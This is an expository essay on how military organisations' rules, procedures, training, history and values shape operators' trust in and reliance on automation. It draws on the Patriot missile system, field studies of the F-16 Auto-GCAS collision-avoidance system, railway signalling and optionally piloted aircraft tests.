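# How Organisational Rules, Procedures and Values Shape Trust in Military Automation

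## Trust in automation and the organisation around it

Automation is technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process that a person would otherwise handle. Armed forces have used it in weapons and aircraft for decades. Whether operators let it act depends partly on the machine and partly on the organisation that trains them, writes their rules and judges them afterwards. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, shows how much the organisation can matter. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army directed crews not to use automatic mode when the system entered service in 1984. In 2002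 the Army made automatic engagement the default in a field manual, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

A change in Patriot's job helps explain the reversal. From 1988 the Army upgraded the system to shoot at short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step by hand, and crews used it that way in the 1991 Gulf War. Still, a lieutenant who joined a Patriot battery in 1985 and one who joined in 2002 had the same choice of modes but opposite instructions about which to use, regardless of what either thought of the machine.

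### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

The most widely used definition of trust comes from the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who in 1995 described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something important, even when one cannot monitor or control them. Applied to machines, trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a system does, based on expectations about it. Because vulnerability is essential to this definition, trust matters little when a clerk uses a spreadsheet to add up small sums, but a great deal when a pilot lets a computer take the controls near the ground.

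In *Trust in automation*, a review of research up to about 2003, Lee and See preferred to call trust an attitude rather than a "willingness", because willingness is already close to action, and action also depends on workload, self-confidence and grasp of the situation. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it or not, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance, which means letting the system act or following its output, is the behaviour. The choice between "willingness" and "attitude" matters little for military cases, but separating trust from reliance is important because an order can determine whether people rely on a system regardless of their beliefs, trust or intentions.

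When orders dictate whether operators use an automatic mode, logs of its use don't measure their trust in it. Suppose a radar operator stands ten watches a month under a standing order to keep her system in automatic. During the month she twice sees it label a friendly helicopter as hostile, and she would switch to manual if she were allowed to. The log still shows automatic mode on all ten watches, so an analyst who inferred trust from it would conclude that she trusts the system completely. Her friend in another unit thinks the same system is excellent, but his log shows no automatic use because his commander forbids it. Her doubts may still show in how closely she watches the screen or how quickly she moves to cancel an engagement, but these are much harder to record.

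Such gaps between trust and use can also arise when no one has given an order. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also matters. In experiments on simulated process control, people who rated their own skill highly and the automatic controller poorly tended to take over by hand, while those with the opposite ratings tended to leave it running.

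Calibration is the match between how far someone trusts a system and what it can do. Too much trust is likely to lead to misuse, which means relying on automation when one should not. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a failed navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little trust is likely to lead to disuse, which means rejecting automation that would help, as some paper-mill operators did with new automatic controllers. Lee and See add that trust can also be well or badly aimed. A crew may have good reason to trust a radar's tracking but poor reason to trust its identification of what it is tracking. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions in this way. An organisation that tells its crews only that "the system works" does nothing to encourage them to make such distinctions.

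Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. *Trusting machine intelligence*, by the Norwegian defence researcher Mayer (2023; not the Mayer of the 1995 definition), describes a study in which a computer recommended de-icing procedures to pilots. These pilots did better than unaided pilots when the computer's advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Automation bias produces misuse, but a standing order can also cause a crew with no bias to misuse automation, and retraining the crew will not correct the order.

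### How trust forms, and where the organisation enters

Lee and See argue that people judge a system on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within that intent. New users often learn about purpose first. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for had high purpose-based trust before they had seen it perform. In a military unit, a manual, a briefing or an instructor provides the equivalent description.

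People process this information in three ways. They sometimes reason from evidence, but more often they trust something because it belongs to a category they trust or because a rule links it to a situation. They also react emotionally when a system meets or violates their expectations, and Lee and See regard these reactions as the strongest influence on what people then do.

Trust leads operators to use automation, and the experience they gain from using it changes their trust. Operators leave a system they distrust switched off, so they learn nothing that might change their minds. This problem is worst with automation that carries out actions, because operators can't watch it work without relying on it, whereas they can check a system that only highlights targets against the raw picture at no risk. Trust also has inertia. In experiments with a simulated plant, a first-order differential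 equation described fairly well how trust changed after a fault, with the largest effect coming at once and the remainder fading exponentially. The time-series model built on this accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. These experiments took place in a laboratory with no military superior present, and Lee and See warn that such data may not carry over to operational settings, where people, procedures and long experience interact.

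They use "organisational context" to mean mainly the communication through which people learn what deserves trust. It includes reputation and gossip, and it reaches people who have never used the system. False alarms normally make people slower to respond, but they cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect, even though the alarm itself had not improved. Formal roles work in a similar way. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the schooling and regulation that the title represents.

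In this account, a rule that fits how the system behaves raises people's expectation that the system will perform during normal operations. When conditions are no longer normal, trust based on the rule can collapse because the assurance behind it no longer applies. Enforcing procedures to build trust may also fail if people's underlying concern is about values.

Lee and See observe that trust matters less in stable, procedure-based hierarchies, where rules remove much of the uncertainty, and an army looks like a standard example. This is a largely valid objection to studying trust in armed forces during routine operation, when operators do what their standing orders require. But Lee and See also hold that trust guides reliance when situations demand something procedures cannot supply, and combat regularly produces such situations. A crew may then have to form its own judgement of a machine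 within seconds, after months of not needing to.

Little evidence supported the weight the model gives to context. Lee and See found very little research on individual, organisational or cultural influences on trust in automation, and none on how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for a system. They mostly extrapolated their advice on organisations from studies of trust between people. The gap has narrowed slowly. A 2015 model by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, which Mayer summarises, divides trust into a person's general disposition, the situation, and what the person has learned. Organisational structure is one of many situational factors in that model. Scott Humr, a US Marine Corps officer writing after the Covid-19 pandemic, still called the literature on how military culture affects trust in AI sparse. This shortage of research is one reason to use contextual analysis,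 the study of trust where the work is done.

### Rules, procedures, training, history and values

"The organisation" is too broad to treat as a single cause. Kahn and colleagues list guidance documents, procurement guidelines, inspections, incentive programmes and stated priorities among its formal influences on automation bias, and norms and training expectations among the informal ones. A shorter breakdown is enough for most purposes.

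A formal rule is a written requirement or permission, such as a rule of engagement. A procedure is the sequence of steps by which a crew operates the system. The two can conflict, as when a rule requires an operator to confirm a target's identity but the procedure leaves four seconds to do it. The procedure then determines what happens. Training refers to what crews practise and, just as importantly, what they never practise. History is what has happened with the system before, as people retell it. Values are the beliefs members of a service or profession hold about good conduct, whether stated or not.

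Test results, training and a system's history can encourage different levels of trust within one unit. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment and soldiers to each other), found that Patriot had misclassified some of the objects it tracked in a series of operational tests, but that this information was not included in operator training or procedures. Meanwhile, the system's apparent success in the 1991 war encouraged confidence in it. Crews who learned about Patriot from the training syllabus would have formed a different picture of it from someone who had read the test reports.

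Values are the hardest of the five to observe, because people do not always act on the ones they profess. The organisational theorist Edgar Schein dealt with this by describing culture at three levels, which Humr applies to armed forces. Artefacts are visible things such as dress, formations and written doctrine. Espoused values are those the organisation declares in vision statements, slogans and codified core values. Underlying assumptions are beliefs so settled that nobody voices them. An outsider can see artefacts and read espoused values, but has to infer assumptions from what people do, particularly when they lose something by doing it.

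Patriot is again an example, though the sorting into Schein's levels is an interpretation and not Hawley's own. American policy has long required "positive human control" over such weapons, which is an espoused value. The manned control station is an artefact that appears to satisfy it. Yet Hawley writes that officials would declare the requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the station, and in his 2007 study he describes a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question". The working assumption was that the machine would be right. People could sincerely believe in human control and also believe that the human would rarely have anything to correct.

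Humr has the opposite worry. He suspects that hierarchy, one of the oldest military assumptions, keeps personnel from accepting AI systems' recommendations, and he wants cultures that promote trust. His evidence is limited to student studies at the Naval Postgraduate School, including one of Marine officers that he says does not represent the Corps. The aim of promoting trust is also questionable as stated. Lee and See advise designing for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and Hawley's evidence indicates that a strongly hierarchical service could trust a machine too much.

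### Command, evidence and blame

An organisation can influence how an operator deals with a machine in three ways. It can require or forbid the machine's use, supply the evidence people use to judge it, and decide who takes the blame when something goes wrong. These categories are used here for convenience and do not come from Lee and See or Schein. A single document, such as an accident report, can fall into more than one of them.

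Orders can change how much crews rely on a system without changing how much they trust it, as the Patriot guidance did in both directions. Over time, orders probably affect trust too, through the loop described above. Compulsory use gives crews experience they would not have sought, and if the system performs well, they may come to trust it. A prohibition prevents crews from gaining the experience that might have justified lifting it.

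Evidence about a system, including test results, certification, briefings, accident reports and stories passed around a squadron, affects how much operators trust it, but changes how much they rely on it only where they have some choice. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US policy group ARI, argues for certifying AI weapons before the contract award, so that the military and Congress share an empirical basis for knowing where a system deserves trust and where it is likely to fail. Such findings would help a crew only if they reached it, which did not happen with Patriot. Much of the evidence is second-hand, so its influence depends on what people think of whoever supplies it. *Organizational Trust in the Canadian Forces* (Adams, Thomson and colleagues, 2008) reviewed research on trust in the organisation itself and listed its structure, practices and culture among the influences. However,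 a pilot may trust the service a great deal and its equipment very little, or the reverse.

An operator who expects punishment for overriding a correct machine, but none for going along with a faulty one, has a reason to go along whatever she believes about the machine. If the penalties are reversed, she has a reason to intervene. There is less direct evidence for this effect of blame than for the other two routes. In the closest experiment in Lee and See's review, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, which was actually the same controller. Trust predicted the decision to delegate more strongly when people believed they were dealing with a machine. As a possible explanation, which they had not tested, the experimenters suggested that people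 may feel they keep responsibility when they delegate to automation but share it when they delegate to a colleague.

After one of Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer directing the engagement, arguing that he should have stopped it. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. ARI similarly attributes the risks of brittleness and opacity in newer weapons to design rather than to operators. Neither source measured what other crews concluded from how the Army assigned fault, although those conclusions would bear on their trust.

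## How organisational influence is studied in context

A researcher who wanted to know what other Patriot crews concluded from the 2003 reprimand would have had to visit their batteries and ask. A laboratory experiment could not have shown this, because student volunteers at a simulated radar have no military careers that an Army board could damage and no colleagues who talk about the last officer it blamed. An experimenter can invent a rule and dock volunteers' pay for breaking it, but cannot reproduce years of service under that rule.

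Experiments isolate a cause by varying it while everything else stays the same. Experiments on trust in automation usually vary the machine, often by changing how frequently it fails, while every participant gets the same instructions from the same person. They can show that reliability matters, but they can't reveal any effect of the institution, because it never changes. Varying the institution as well would soon require an impractical number of people. Testing two versions of each of six organisational factors, such as the rule in force and the rank of the instructor, would involve 64 combinations and, with 20 pilots for each, 1,280 pilots. Designs that skip some combinations need fewer, but people who have used a new military system are scarce. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, states that in real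 operations there are usually many more variables of interest than data points, and that investigators do not control events.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) add in *Understanding Is Key* that laboratory participants are usually novices and that some aspects of trust take longer to develop than an experiment lasts. Laboratory automation also tends to be either on or off, whereas operators at work can often overrule one decision and leave the rest to the machine.

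In *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne make a broader criticism of research that divides trust into measurable factors. They argue that it concentrates on one user and one machine, leaves out the wider structures around both, and suits a defence community that tends to see technology as the driver of change. In their example, a parachutist relies on the parachute because of trust in the people who made, packed and maintained it. A questionnaire about the parachute alone would not measure trust in those people.

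Still, some organisational influences can be studied in the laboratory, as in the rumour experiment by Bliss and colleagues, and experiments remain the best way to establish causes. Workplace research is most useful for identifying which influences are worth testing.

### The Auto-GCAS case study

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter to stop it hitting the ground. Nhut Ho, a professor of mechanical engineering at California State University, Northridge, led a study of trust in the system from 2012 to 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work and that NASA and the Air Force Flight Test Center collaborated on it. The published findings use data from before the Air Force brought Auto-GCAS into the F-16 fleet in September 2014.

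In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues give three reasons for choosing this system. It takes control from the pilot abruptly, so trusting it is a serious matter. Its three decades of development provided plenty of history. The researchers also already had working relationships with the organisations and people running the programme, which made the study feasible but meant that they began it on friendly terms with the people running it.

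Niedober and colleagues planned three linked cases, covering the experimental test pilots, the engineers, and the managers who led the programme. They could then check one group's answers against another's. For example, the engineers answered questions about their own trust and then predicted the pilots' answers, and the team compared these predictions with what the pilots had said. The managers' results and a comparison of all three groups were left to later papers.

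The design drew on two sociological traditions. One is the extended case method, in which researchers take part in people's daily lives, compare what they see with an existing theory, and trace whatever doesn't fit to history and to forces outside the setting. It began with the Manchester School of social anthropology, whose members stopped asking informants what people ought to do and began recording in their diaries what people did. The sociologist Michael Burawoy explains the method in *The Extended Case Method*, using his own research in Zambia's copper mines between 1968 and 1972.

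Burawoy took a job in the mining industry's personnel research unit because outsiders could not study how the companies were replacing white managers with Zambians after independence. Government figures suggested that the replacement was going well. Underground, he found that the companies had made Zambians mine captains but had promoted a number of the old white captains to a new post above them, where they kept many of their former powers. Anyone reading the organisation chart would have thought the Zambian captain was in charge. Someone who studied a weapons crew only through its regulations could be just as wrong about which person or machine makes the decisions.

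The other tradition is grounded theory, which Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. Researchers begin with material such as interviews and field notes, attach short labels called codes to passages, compare the passages, and build hypotheses from the patterns. *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research* (Timmermans and Tavory, 2012) quotes Glaser and Strauss's advice to ignore the existing literature at first, so that borrowed concepts do not contaminate the new categories. Burawoy developed his version of the extended case method in opposition to this approach. His method requires a theory from the outset because, as *The Extended Case Method in Practice* (Wadham, 2012) describes it, the aim is to find anomalies, where what happens does not fit the theory. Antoine (2026) calls the roles of theory in the two methods almost antagonistic.

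Ho's team split into two groups. One read the literature on trust, on Auto-GCAS and its predecessors, and on the organisations involved, from which the team drew hypotheses. The other worked on the surveys and open-ended interviews, which were meant to produce a second set of hypotheses. The team then compared the two sets to see where they agreed or differed.

Agreement between the two sets of hypotheses is weaker confirmation than the two-track design implies if the interviewers and those reading the literature shared their ideas. Koltai and colleagues do not report keeping the groups apart, and they coded the literature review together with the interviews, which suggests some mixing. Timmermans and Tavory would probably not mind the mixing, since they argue that researchers need to know many theories to recognise a surprising observation. Neither the pilot paper nor the engineer paper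 lists which hypotheses agreed.

### Access, interviews and observation

Experimental test pilots are few and busy, and the researchers could not pay them because they participated as part of their Air Force duties. Insiders introduced the researchers, helped recruit participants and arranged visits to Edwards, Nellis, Shaw and Hill air bases. The researchers also had to learn the pilots' technical language to follow the conversation and earn their respect.

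They recruited 15 pilots, 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65. All had flown Auto-GCAS at least once, and their median experience with it was two and a half years. Another 15 people, including one woman, completed the engineers' survey, and 12 of them were also interviewed. Thirteen of the 15 were flight-test engineers, who had worked on the system for one to 20 years. One of the other two had prepared the business case for it.

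Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) had planned two-hour interviews with pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots couldn't spare that long, so the researchers put questions into an online questionnaire and used each person's answers to prepare a one-hour follow-up interview. These interviews lasted about 20 to 60 minutes, with two to four interviewers in the room. Most of the questionnaire was about the engineers and managers rather than the machine, which is unusual for a trust survey and reflects the study's interest in organisations.

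The researchers had planned to observe only test missions, but their contacts gave them wider access. They followed missions from the pre-flight briefing to the debriefing, attended test pilots' conferences, and joined meals and after-work gatherings. Informal settings are useful because people may answer a questionnaire the way their service would want and then talk differently over dinner. Researchers can also hear rumours there that they would not have thought to ask about. For instance, some pilots believed they had flown Auto-GCAS when they had flown a different system, and a survey would have recorded this as experience with Auto-GCAS.

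The team recorded the interviews and coded them, along with the questionnaires and field notes, in NVivo, a program for organising and labelling qualitative material. The team used the codes to assemble a history of the events, people and meetings that had shaped trust in the system.

### From an interview remark to a hypothesis

Pilots said in interviews that they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. Koltai and colleagues paraphrase this remark without saying how many pilots made it or which code they gave it, so the coding described next is only an illustration of the procedure.

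A researcher reading the transcript might label the passage "who presents the system". She would then look for other material for the same label, perhaps a questionnaire answer about first hearing of Auto-GCAS or a field note on who gave a briefing. As she collected passages, she might notice that pilots trust colleagues for different reasons. One pilot trusts a colleague because they share a profession, and another because the colleague has flown the system and can describe what it does. She would need to split the label, because the two reasons predict different responses to a pilot who recommends a system without having flown it.

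She might hypothesise that pilots who first hear about a system from another pilot start with more trust than those who hear about it from an engineer. The literature group, drawing on Lee and See's account of reputation, might have predicted only that trust depends on the source of the information. The source would matter in both hypotheses, and the interviews would let her specify which source matters to these pilots.

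The same pilots also said that their high opinion of the engineers had raised their trust in Auto-GCAS before they flew it, so their preference for hearing from a pilot can't simply mean that they distrusted engineers. Hearing from a pilot may matter most to those who have never met the engineers, which would describe nearly everyone in an ordinary squadron. Koltai and colleagues linked the preference to the way advocates had promoted Auto-GCAS to decision-makers, and concluded that the credibility of whoever recommends a system matters to both pilots and decision-makers.

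### What the study can support

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had helped to develop and test the system, which may have biased the results in the system's favour. The same concern applies to two of the researchers. Artemio Cacanindin was chief engineer of the unit responsible for flight-testing Auto-GCAS on the F-16, and Mark Skoog of NASA led a Defense Department group on collision avoidance. Their knowledge must have helped the team ask sensible questions, but a pilot who thought the programme wasted money might have been less likely to hear about the study and less frank if interviewed.

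The paper also acknowledges that its qualitative data do not allow causal conclusions. In this programme the system performed well and the pilots respected the engineers, so the study can't determine how much each contributed to the pilots' trust. A second programme with a good system but poor working relationships would have helped to separate the two effects. The pilots' own explanations are some evidence, but people often misjudge what influenced them.

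The pilots were also very alike. All 15 were white and born in the United States, and the team failed to recruit foreign pilots who had flown Auto-GCAS. It still reports a possible national difference, based on the views of a few Americans with experience abroad. They thought that pilots from countries where ground controllers direct the flying, and from East Asian cultures they considered hierarchical, might comply with the system more readily. Koltai and colleagues call these remarks evidence in one sentence and a hypothesis a few lines later. "Hypothesis" is the better word, because the remarks mainly show what some American test pilots believe about foreign ones.

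A proposed experiment would test for causes by varying the cockpit display. Auto-GCAS can show two arrowheads, called chevrons, that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point at which the system takes over. Pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons gave useful warning or would tempt people to fly lower. In the experiment, some pilots would fly a simulator with chevrons and others without, and researchers would compare the changes in their altitude. The researchers could also measure trust, perceived risk, attitudes to safety and how capable the pilots felt at low altitude.

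If participants were randomly assigned to see the chevrons or not, a consistent difference in altitude would be good evidence that the display caused it, at least in a simulator, where flying too low carries no risk of death. But the experiment would not test an organisational influence. The same design could do so if one group received a briefing from a pilot and another received the same briefing from an engineer, although Koltai and colleagues did not suggest this extension. Lachance describes how the Air Force Research Laboratory instead took questions from Ho's study into a four-year field study of operational pilots.

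### Railway signallers and test flights

Interviews rely on what people say about their trust. Balfe and colleagues compared what signallers said with what they did in British railway signalling centres where an automatic system sets routes for trains. Signallers may let the system run, intervene in a single decision or switch it off. Because they can choose, how often they intervene is a better guide to their trust than it would be if they were following a standing order.

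An observer sat with 21 signallers for 24 sessions, each from 4:30 to 6:00 pm. Every five seconds the observer recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about the system. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted it and understood how it worked. Ratings of its competence, which laboratory studies had found to be especially important, did not differ between signallers who intervened more and those who intervened less.

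The finding about understanding is suggestive, but the comparison of high and low interveners involved only 13 people. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, there were 57 possible comparisons, and about three would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. Nine reached it, which is more than chance would normally produce, but the answers overlap too much to count as nine separate findings.

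Observation also failed to explain some behaviour. One signaller, seen twice at the same workstation with trains running smoothly both times, intervened far more in one session than in the other. Balfe and colleagues say that the method records what happens but not why. It was also poorly suited to detecting organisational influence. They had picked the four centres partly because use of the automation reportedly differed between them, which might have reflected local customs or management. But they sorted signallers into high and low groups by comparing people at the same workstation, which sensibly removed differences in traffic but also removed any differences in local custom.

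Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, had much longer recordings of far fewer people. From 2021 to 2023, the Canadian company Ribbit tested a light aircraft that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself while a pilot on board or on the ground supervised. Three engineers and two pilots later reviewed about 200 hours of data, including cockpit video and graphs of the aircraft's behaviour. For each stage of a flight, they estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft and how much trust the situation had required, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, the pilot takes over when trust falls below the required level.

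This method captures changes that a single questionnaire would miss, such as the pilot's hand hovering over the disengage switch during take-off. But nobody recorded trust at the time. The participants inferred it partly from when the pilot disengaged the autopilot, so their trust curves are not independent evidence of why the pilot did so. Five of the seven authors also worked for Ribbit.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples has a simpler organisational explanation. Pilots sometimes taxied by hand when the day's test had nothing to do with taxiing, because the automation accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. Wang and colleagues represent this as impatience raising the threshold above the pilot's trust. The purpose of the flight, which the test plan had set in advance, seems to have mattered as much. A pilot with another test to get to may not want to wait for the automation,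 even if they think it is perfectly safe.

### Accident inquiries and hindsight

Wang's participants knew how each flight had ended when they rated their trust, which could have affected their ratings. Similarly, the Auto-GCAS pilots were asked to mark on a graph how far they had trusted the system at the start, sometimes years earlier, and later experience can alter such memories. The problem is greater in an accident inquiry, because everyone involved knows that the decision ended in disaster.

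Inquiries are nevertheless hard to replace, because they examine decisions made with lives at stake, and military investigators can often obtain logs and testimony that a university team would never see. Some of the best-known research on military automation, including Kahn and colleagues' work on Army and Navy air defence, depends on such cases.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see it as more predictable than it was. Suppose a crew has 15 seconds to judge an aircraft that its system has labelled hostile. Four indications support the label and one contradicts it. If the aircraft turns out to be friendly, an investigator can focus on the contradictory indication and ask why nobody acted on it. But the crew had to weigh all five without knowing which would matter, and may have learned in training that the system was usually right. The investigator can therefore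 mistake the crew's trust in the system for carelessness, even if it was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

Inquiries also select their cases by outcome. If crews accepted the machine's identification 1,000 times without checking and it was wrong once, the inquiry would examine only the time it was wrong. It might establish that the crew did not check, but it could not show that failing to check was unusual, or that crews who did check avoided accidents. Witnesses who fear punishment also have reason to describe their trust in the way that makes them look least to blame.

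Researchers can reduce these problems by relying on documents written before the accident, such as syllabuses, test reports and standing orders, which show what the organisation was telling its crews at the time. The investigator still chooses which documents to quote, and hindsight can also influence that choice. Records of uneventful engagements by similar crews would allow a fairer comparison, but armed forces have less reason to collect or publish them.

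## The F-16 ground-collision system before it entered service

The US Air Force and its partners developed Auto-GCAS to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after becoming disoriented or blacking out in a hard turn. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force had already put six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the accident rate per flying hour had not changed. Pilots who had blacked out couldn't respond to warnings, and others found that the warnings came too early. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to tune such warnings out or turn the systems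 off. The designers of Auto-GCAS treated this disuse as a problem they had to solve before the system could save anyone.

### From terrain map to recovery

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation place the aircraft on the map, and the computer scans the ground ahead. According to Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, the computer sorts the scanned points into bands by distance and keeps only the greatest height in each band, which produces a two-dimensional profile like a skyline. This simplification is cautious because it treats a peak near the edge of the scan as if it stood directly in the aircraft's path.

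Meanwhile, the computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. The prediction covers a short delay, the recovery manoeuvre and the climb that follows, and accounts for the aircraft's weight, load and thrust. The computer also adds margins for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction itself. Air Force Reserve Command explains that the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile.

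The autopilot then rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. An Aviation Week writer who flew in the test aircraft after trials in 1998 described the experience in *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. The aircraft rolled at 180 degrees a second, and if it was upside down with its nose low, the autopilot first pushed the nose towards the sky, throwing the crew up against their straps. In one demonstration, a data cartridge stowed in the front cockpit broke through its cover and hit the canopy.

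### The 1.5-second limit

A recovery that starts too early is a nuisance to a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Earlier efforts used height above the ground to judge what counted as too early, but height is a poor guide because a steep, fast dive takes far more room to escape than a shallow one. The Auto-GCAS team instead measured the available reaction time, which is the time left until the last moment at which the strongest available pull-up would still clear the ground.

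Suppose one aircraft is losing 100 feet of height a second and needs 150 feet to recover, while another is losing 900 feet a second and needs 4,000 feet. A system set to act at 1,000 feet would interrupt the first pilot 8.5 seconds earlier than necessary and act far too late to save the second. A system set to act one second before recovery became impossible would pull up the first aircraft at 250 feet and the second at 4,900 feet.

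To find out how much time pilots would tolerate, the team had test pilots fly towards terrain in varied conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Niedober and colleagues explain that the pilots then rated their anxiety so that the team could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The pilots seemed to judge how sharply the aircraft could turn away, then add a buffer for uncertainties such as turbulence or poor visibility. An acceptable recovery had to be timely and aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A single equation could approximate the timing, with a maximum of 1.5 seconds before the last moment.

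Some accounts describe the 1.5 seconds more loosely, as time before hitting the ground. The figure is also an upper limit, although Koltai and colleagues describe it as the point at which the system acts. Burns told Air Force Magazine that her team designed Auto-GCAS to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. The engineers treated the full 1.5 seconds as an error budget. Errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot could make the system act somewhat early without a pilot finding it a nuisance, as long as their combined effect stayed within the budget.

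This limit, set by measuring how much pilots disliked interruptions, also ruled out relying on a warning. Previous work had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A dependable warning would therefore have to come at least two seconds before the last moment for recovery, but pilots would not accept one more than 1.5 seconds before it. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible and that the designer has to automate the recovery.

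The measurement came from test pilots, who may be comfortable closer to the ground than most pilots. After one run at a mountainside, the pilot flying the Aviation Week writer said the recovery had come close to the limit of his comfort, which was nearer the ground than his passenger's. This difference probably has little effect on whether pilots find the system a nuisance, because a squadron pilot who wants a larger buffer would already have pulled up by the time the system acted. A pilot bolder than the test pilots would have more reason to complain, but when the test pilots dived at a mountain at 30 degrees, none would let the system wait until the aircraft was within 100 feet of the surface.

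### Three requirements in order

The designers worked to three ranked requirements, which Niedober and colleagues word as "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collision". Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains that the first means the system must never cause a loss of controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. The second means it must stay in the background during low-level missions, ground attack, air combat and close formation flying. Preventing collisions ranks last, although it is the system's whole purpose.

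The ranking affects what the system does when information is poor. Skoog, who managed the project for NASA, wrote that the system should manoeuvre the aircraft only if this was reasonably certain not to make matters worse. If the computer's integrity checks suggest that its position is unreliable, the first requirement favours not intervening, even though the aircraft might be heading for a hillside. Acting three seconds early would leave a larger margin for error but interrupt many low passes. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb and colleagues, 2011) states that preventing nuisances has a higher priority than recovering the aircraft.

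The usual argument for ranking non-interference above crash prevention is that pilots can switch off a system that irritates them. Suppose a cautious version would prevent 98% of crashes if always on, but pilots find it so irritating that they use it on only half their flights. If the risk is the same on every flight, it prevents 49% of crashes. A less cautious version that pilots always leave on might prevent 90%. By this reasoning the ranking saves lives, and the experience with the six warning systems supports it. But fighter pilots also value completing the mission without interference for its own sake, and the second requirement reflects that. The designers didn't have to decide which justification mattered more, because both led to the same ranking.

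Pilots also valued having final authority over the aircraft, but the designers gave them less of it than they first wanted. The test team at first let the pilot override the automatic recovery at any time. In tests over varied terrain, an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of extra feet of height. After these tests and talks with pilots testing the F-22, the team locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, and could cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. Flight data changed the team's view of final authority within a few years, which suggests that the principle was firm but that its meaning in practice was negotiable.

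### Three decades of development

Work on the system began in 1984 on an F-16 that the Air Force used to test new technologies. The first version measured height with a radar altimeter and worked in only some flight conditions. Until 1997 the Air Force treated the system as a safety aid for other tests on that aircraft, not as a main subject of research. Even so, the team added digital terrain maps between 1990 and 1992, and in 1995 the system saved the test aircraft from crashing.

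By 1996 the Air Force had no more money for the system, so the team looked abroad and Sweden joined. Swedish pilots routinely flew 100 feet above mountains, and the Aviation Week writer reported that their air force had roughly twice the US rate of controlled flight into terrain. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (1998) report in *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* that the Swedish defence procurement agency and the aircraft maker Saab took part, and that the system was intended for the F-16 and the Swedish JAS 39. The partnership paid for the nuisance tests in 1997 and, in 1998, for the first programme devoted to Auto-GCAS. In 29 flights that year, the team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres. The Aviation Week writer judged the system about 95% ready, but there was no funded programme to finish it.

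Demonstrations for the Pentagon's live-fire testing office and Air Combat Command followed in 2000 and 2001. Niedober and colleagues identify a May 2003 memo as the turning point. In it, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld told the services to halve their accidents within two years. Behind the memo was a rise in aviation losses. According to Elliott's *Rumsfeld*, aviation accidents had killed 82 service members in the 2002 fiscal year, 17 more than the year before, and the number of aircraft destroyed had risen from 46 to 63. The memo did not mandate Auto-GCAS, but it made senior officials answerable for an accident count that the system could reduce.

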